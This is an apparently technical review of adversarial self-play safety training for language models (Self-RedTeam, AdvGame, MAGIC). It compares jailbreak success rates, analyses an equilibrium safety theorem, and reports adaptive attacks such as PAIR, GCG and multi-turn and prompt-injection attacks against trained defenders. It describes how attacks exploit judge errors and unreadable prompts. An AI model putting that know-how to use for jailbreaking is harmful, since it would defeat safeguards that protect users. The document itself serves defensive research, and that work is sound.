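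Five models were trained with Self-RedTeam. Four had already received standard safety training, and the fifth was a version of Llama with its safety behaviour removed. The table gives their results before and after Self-RedTeam, using plain requests from the WildGuardTest benchmark and disguised ones from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests answered |
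|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 2.2% → 0.5% | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 2.7% → 0.2% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 2.2% → 0.0% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.3% → 0.3% | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, safety removed | 55.3% → 1.9% | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 95% across 14 safety benchmarks. The 95% matches the result for plain requests to Llama, which rarely succeeded in the first place. Averaged over nine measures of how well a model handles harmful requests, the four models with safety training improved by between 33% and 45%.

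Self-play also produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks.

In Liu and colleagues' tests of the 14B Qwen model, disguised harmful requests succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Self-play without the additional helpful answers lowered their success rate to 27.2%, but the model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

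Other teams found smaller gains on some tests. Liu and colleagues report that training reduced the success rate of DAN, a set of well-known jailbreaks, against the 7B Qwen model from 39.0% to 22.2%. Paulus and colleagues tested the publicly released version and measured 36.3% both before and after training. Wen, He and colleagues measured 32.7% before and 32.3% after in *MAGIC* (2026). These results don't show that the original figures are wrong, because the teams scored answers differently and the released model may not be the one in Liu and colleagues' final paper.

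### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. In their idealised version of the game, the defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe answer, and 0 for a refusal.

Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sends that prompt gives the defender a payoff of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's equilibrium payoff is −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing every prompt, so it is not playing a best response, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

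The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. A defender that randomises can be at equilibrium and still be unsafe. Suppose the attacker always sends a request for which refusal is the best safe answer, so both players earn 0. The defender answers some other prompt, which the attacker never sends, with a perfect answer worth 1 half the time and an unsafe answer worth −1 the other half. The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt.

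Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. They use a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Such a defender never gives an unsafe answer, because a refusal would be better. This extends the guarantee to every prompt, but mostly because the definition already assumes it. Training corrects the defender only on prompts that come up, so it gives no direct reason to expect a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

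The theorem also holds for approximate equilibria. An exploitability of E means that the two players could gain 2E in total by switching policies. The defender's average reward on any single prompt is then at least −2E, so if safe answers earn 0, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most 2E on any prompt.

However, trained models are far from meeting this condition. Liu and colleagues ran their safety tests without random sampling, so a prompt that succeeded once should succeed every time. In the idealised game, where the attacker may send any prompt, one such prompt puts exploitability at 0.5 or more. Against the 7B model, nearly half of the disguised requests succeeded. The attacker it trained with was much easier to resist, as the defender's rate of harmless answers settled near 100% during training.

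The theorem also defines safety by the judge's verdict. If the judge wrongly passes a harmful answer, training gives the defender no incentive to avoid it and the attacker no reward for finding it, so the error remains. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with a different judge, scoring some attacks with independent judges, and using benchmarks with predefined labels. The gains held in all three checks. This is good evidence that the average improvement is real, but an attacker could still succeed by using only the cases the judge gets wrong.

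The assumption about refusals depends on the weights in the reward table. Refusing a harmless request earns h − f, and a harmful answer to a prompt labelled harmless earns −h + f. The proof works if h > f, because refusals then always earn more than 0 and harmful answers always earn less. If h = f, both earn 0, and the theorem no longer rules out harmful answers to prompts that the judge mistakes for harmless ones.

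### What the bonuses and penalties change

Liu and colleagues treat the bonuses for format and for keeping the seed's label, which are not part of the zero-sum game, as soft versions of rules that limit which policies are allowed. Both players must follow the format. The attacker must also still be able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. As the weight on these rules grows, the game approaches a zero-sum game between the permitted policies, and Liu and colleagues state that the theorem applies unchanged to that game.

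The proof needs a small repair, though, because it compares the defender with one that refuses every prompt, which the rules forbid. The proof works if at least one permitted defender responds safely to every prompt, but the original theorem did not make this assumption.

The guarantee also covers only attackers that follow the rules, and real attackers don't have to. The bonus for keeping the seed's label may even discourage useful training attacks, because the attacker loses the bonus if it disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels it harmless.

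The KL penalty affects the two players differently. For the defender, if a safe answer earns 1 more than an unsafe one, the softmax rule multiplies the starting model's odds of an unsafe answer by e^(−1/β), where β is the penalty's weight (the temperature of earlier sections). If the starting model answers a prompt unsafely 86% of the time, the fully trained defender would do so about 0.03% of the time at β = 0.1 and practically never at β = 0.01. The penalty therefore rules out perfect safety, but it can't explain why half of the disguised requests still succeed. Incomplete training and poor generalisation to new prompts are more likely causes.

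The penalty can keep the attacker from finding whole categories of weakness. Suppose an unreadable string would always succeed, but the starting model writes it with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. If success is worth 1, ordinary prompts earn nothing and the penalty has weight β, the optimal attacker's odds of sending the string are 10⁻⁴⁰ × e^(1/β). At β = 0.01 the odds are about 2,700 to 1, so the attacker would almost always send it. At β = 0.1 they are about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, so the string would never come up in training. In practice, even an attacker with the weaker penalty is unlikely to find such a string by sampling.

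### Whether the game should be zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues argue that Self-RedTeam's design has two faults, and they propose an alternative called AdvGame. The first is that a zero-sum attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, even if the defender only produces gibberish, so the attacker can learn to confuse the defender instead of looking for harmful answers. AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender does the opposite of what it should. On a harmful request, the defender should deflect by steering toward safe, related information, and the attacker is rewarded if it complies. On a harmless request, the defender should comply, and the attacker is rewarded if it deflects. A simplified scoring for a harmful request shows the difference.

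| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a harmful answer, but the AdvGame attacker gains nothing from gibberish. The AdvGame players' interests are still almost directly opposed when the answer is readable.

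This objection applies less to Self-RedTeam's three labels than to a judge that grades answer quality. Gibberish would presumably be labelled neither harmful nor a refusal. The defender would get h − f for answering a harmful prompt with gibberish, so the attacker would gain something, but less than from a harmful answer. The defender would get the full h + f for answering a harmless prompt with gibberish. The labels alone therefore give the defender little reason to write well, which may be why self-play without the extra helpful answers hurt conversational quality.

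The second objection is to sharing parameters between the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that mixing the two roles biases exploration, and that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted will necessarily be unsafe as a defender. AdvGame therefore trains two separate models.

Liu and colleagues mention AdvGame as concurrent work but do not seem to have replied to it directly. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also trains one model in both roles, takes the opposite view of zero-sum rewards, arguing that they prevent degenerate solutions in which both sides improve together. The two positions are compatible if the right choice of reward depends on whether the roles share a model. A single model that receives both rewards could raise its total by cooperating with itself, unless the rewards always sum to zero. Separate models have less opportunity to do this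 because each receives only its own reward.

Without the zero-sum structure, the minimax theorem no longer applies. Paulus and colleagues show that their game still has a unique equilibrium, because the KL-regularised best answer to each prompt does not depend on the attacker. But their derivation lets this answer depend on the seed, which the real defender cannot see. If the same prompt could plausibly come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the best answer depends on how often the attacker sends it for each kind of seed. The attacker can then bluff, as in poker, which makes the defender's problem harder than in the derivation.

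### How AdvGame trains

AdvGame's judge compares two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models tend to be better at comparisons than at consistent scores. The training rule, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the softmax rule for a KL-regularised policy. If π is the optimal policy, ρ the reference and R the reward, dividing the rule for one answer y by the rule for another answer z gives

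R(y) − R(z) = β ln[ π(y) ρ(z) / (ρ(y) π(z)) ]

The policy's probabilities therefore imply a reward difference, and training adjusts these probabilities until the implied differences match the judge's choices. Both players use this rule with β = 0.1. The judge also checks whether the attacker's prompt keeps the seed's meaning, and an unfaithful prompt always loses to a faithful one.

Running averages of the attacker and defender generate the prompts and answers used for training, and also serve as the final models. The reference stays fixed at the starting model, unlike the moving references in EMAgnet and GARIP. Without averaging, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the latest model overfits to recent changes, which makes training unstable.

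The table compares results measured by Paulus and colleagues. The first four rows give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, so lower is better. Higher is better in the last two rows, which give the percentage of disguised harmless requests answered and the score on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness.

| Test | Qwen 7B: original | Qwen: Self-RedTeam | Qwen: AdvGame | Llama 8B: original | Llama: Self-RedTeam | Llama: AdvGame |
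|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame does better than Self-RedTeam on seven of the eight safety comparisons and on usefulness, but it refuses slightly more of the disguised harmless requests. The Llama comparison is less reliable because Paulus and colleagues trained that Self-RedTeam model themselves. It answered 72.8% of the harmless requests, compared with 93.6% in the original paper, so their run may not have fully reproduced the method.

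AdvGame runs could also use far more computation than Self-RedTeam runs. A Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four GPUs (8 to 16 GPU-hours), while an AdvGame run could use 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours (768 GPU-hours). AdvGame's judge for the Qwen experiments has 32 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Self-RedTeam's.

### How much the game contributes

No published experiment changes only the reward structure or only the parameter sharing. The closest experiment tests a version of AdvGame that uses scalar scores and GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares each sampled answer with the average of its group. These changes make it more like Self-RedTeam, but it keeps AdvGame's separate models and non-zero-sum rewards. On the 7B Qwen model, 22.3% of WildJailbreak attacks and 14.9% of HarmBench attacks succeeded against it. Both figures are lower than Self-RedTeam's but well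 above those of the full version of AdvGame, so much of AdvGame's advantage probably comes from its judge, training rule and averaging.

Paulus and colleagues also removed one component of the full method at a time.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker not trained to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
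| No averaged models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker helped, but less than the comparison judge or the averaging did. The method keeps most of its safety gains without an adaptive opponent, even though the adaptive opponent makes this a game.

MAGIC gives similar evidence from a zero-sum game between two separate models. With no attacker, the defender let 12.7% of disguised harmful requests succeed, compared with 19.8% after full training. But it answered only 49.6% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 96.8% after full training. In this experiment, the game taught the defender to distinguish the two kinds of request but did not make it safer.

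MAGIC also did much better than Self-RedTeam in the MAGIC paper's tests, which suggests that zero-sum rewards can work well with separate models. But the paper's main safety evaluation uses the same judge as MAGIC's training, and MAGIC's lead was smaller when GPT-4o judged the answers.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) challenge another of AdvGame's findings, that GRPO is unstable in this setting. They used GRPO to train separate attacker and defender models, starting with the attacker alone and then alternating updates between the two. The defenders reached competitive safety and kept their general abilities. But the attacks became less varied during training, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem. The researchers warn that this loss of variety may make the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks.

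### Preference games

Language model developers also use self-play without an attacker, to find answers that people prefer. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, two policies answer the same request, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its answer. This game has an equilibrium even when preferences are cyclic. For example, if judges prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, no set of scores for the three answers can reproduce those choices, but the equilibrium still exists.

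Paulus and colleagues write the objective as

P(π beats π′) − β KL(π, ρ) + β KL(π′, ρ)

where one policy π maximises and its rival π′ minimises. The game treats the two policies symmetrically, so its value is 1/2. The equilibrium policy π* therefore satisfies, against every rival π′,

P(π* beats π′) ≥ 1/2 + β [ KL(π*, ρ) − KL(π′, ρ) ]

Without the penalty, no rival could win more than half the time. With β = 0.1, a rival whose KL divergence from the reference exceeds that of π* by 2 could win up to 70% of the time.

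Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, resembles magnetic mirror descent. In each round it mixes the current policy with the reference by multiplying powers of their probabilities, then improves on this mixture with a KL penalty for moving away from it. For policies stored as tables, the last iterate converges to the regularised equilibrium. With a large language model, sampling exactly from the mixture would require summing over every possible answer, so one practical substitute is a running average of the model. AdvGame takes its averaged models from this work.

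Magnetic preference optimisation applies magnetic mirror descent to the same kind of game. It also updates the reference policy, aiming to reach the equilibrium of the original game rather than that of the regularised one.

The guarantee "against every rival policy" does not imply resistance to attack, because the rival in a preference game answers the same request as the policy and cannot choose that request. A rare jailbreak prompt therefore hardly affects the policy's win rate, just as rare positions hardly affected KataGo's self-play results, but an attacker would send it every time.

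### Attacks on the finished defender

An automated attack that adapts its prompts to the finished defender is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, which cannot show how the defender holds up against an adaptive attacker. Paulus and colleagues ran three established attacks of this kind on the 7B Qwen models: PAIR and TAP, which produce readable prompts, and GCG, whose prompts are mostly unreadable. They also used the attacker trained with AdvGame, allowing it ten attempts per request.

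| Attack | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's advantage disappears against the unreadable prompts, which its attacker would hardly ever have produced. Paulus and colleagues designed the method for readable attacks and suggest that a separate filter could catch unreadable ones.

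Attacks that continue over several turns of conversation succeed much more often. When Liu and colleagues tried one on 50 harmful requests, its success rate against the 7B model was 88% before Self-RedTeam and 80% after, a difference of only four requests. In Wen and colleagues' tests of the same attack, the rate fell from 94.9% to 89.9% with Self-RedTeam and to 85.4% with MAGIC. These attacks count as successful if any of several attempts works, which is reasonable when a user can retry freely.

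The most demanding test is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, as researchers did in Go. None of the results above comes from such a test, and more recent papers only approximate it.

*CoER* (2026) trains a defender against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. Six attackers had success rates of 0.18% to 0.47% against the finished defender, compared with 15.10% to 31.29% against a version trained without one of the stages. But the attackers were frozen during these tests, so they couldn't adapt to the defender as the Go attacker did to the defended KataGo networks.

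*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) follows an attacker that keeps learning while the defender receives updates. By the later rounds, the defender had learned its training examples almost perfectly. The attacker still succeeded 57% to 65% of the time in the last four iterations, about as often as an attacker facing a defender that never changed. The experiment used a single random seed, and the defender updates were very short, so longer training might have worked better.

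*Climbing the Hill* (2026), which tests prompt injection against frontier models, shows most clearly how much further training can strengthen an attacker. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 35.5% of cases against a different model, Muse Spark 1.2. After further training against Muse Spark, it succeeded in 82.3%. The first figure alone would have badly underestimated Muse Spark's vulnerability. The experiment did not compare ways of training the target, so it does not show whether attacker-defender training would have helped.

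Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of Self-RedTeam or AdvGame. A failed attack would give only a lower bound on exploitability, but training an attacker with as much computation as a whole Self-RedTeam run would take 8 to 16 GPU-hours, whereas the cyclic attack on the Go program KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days.
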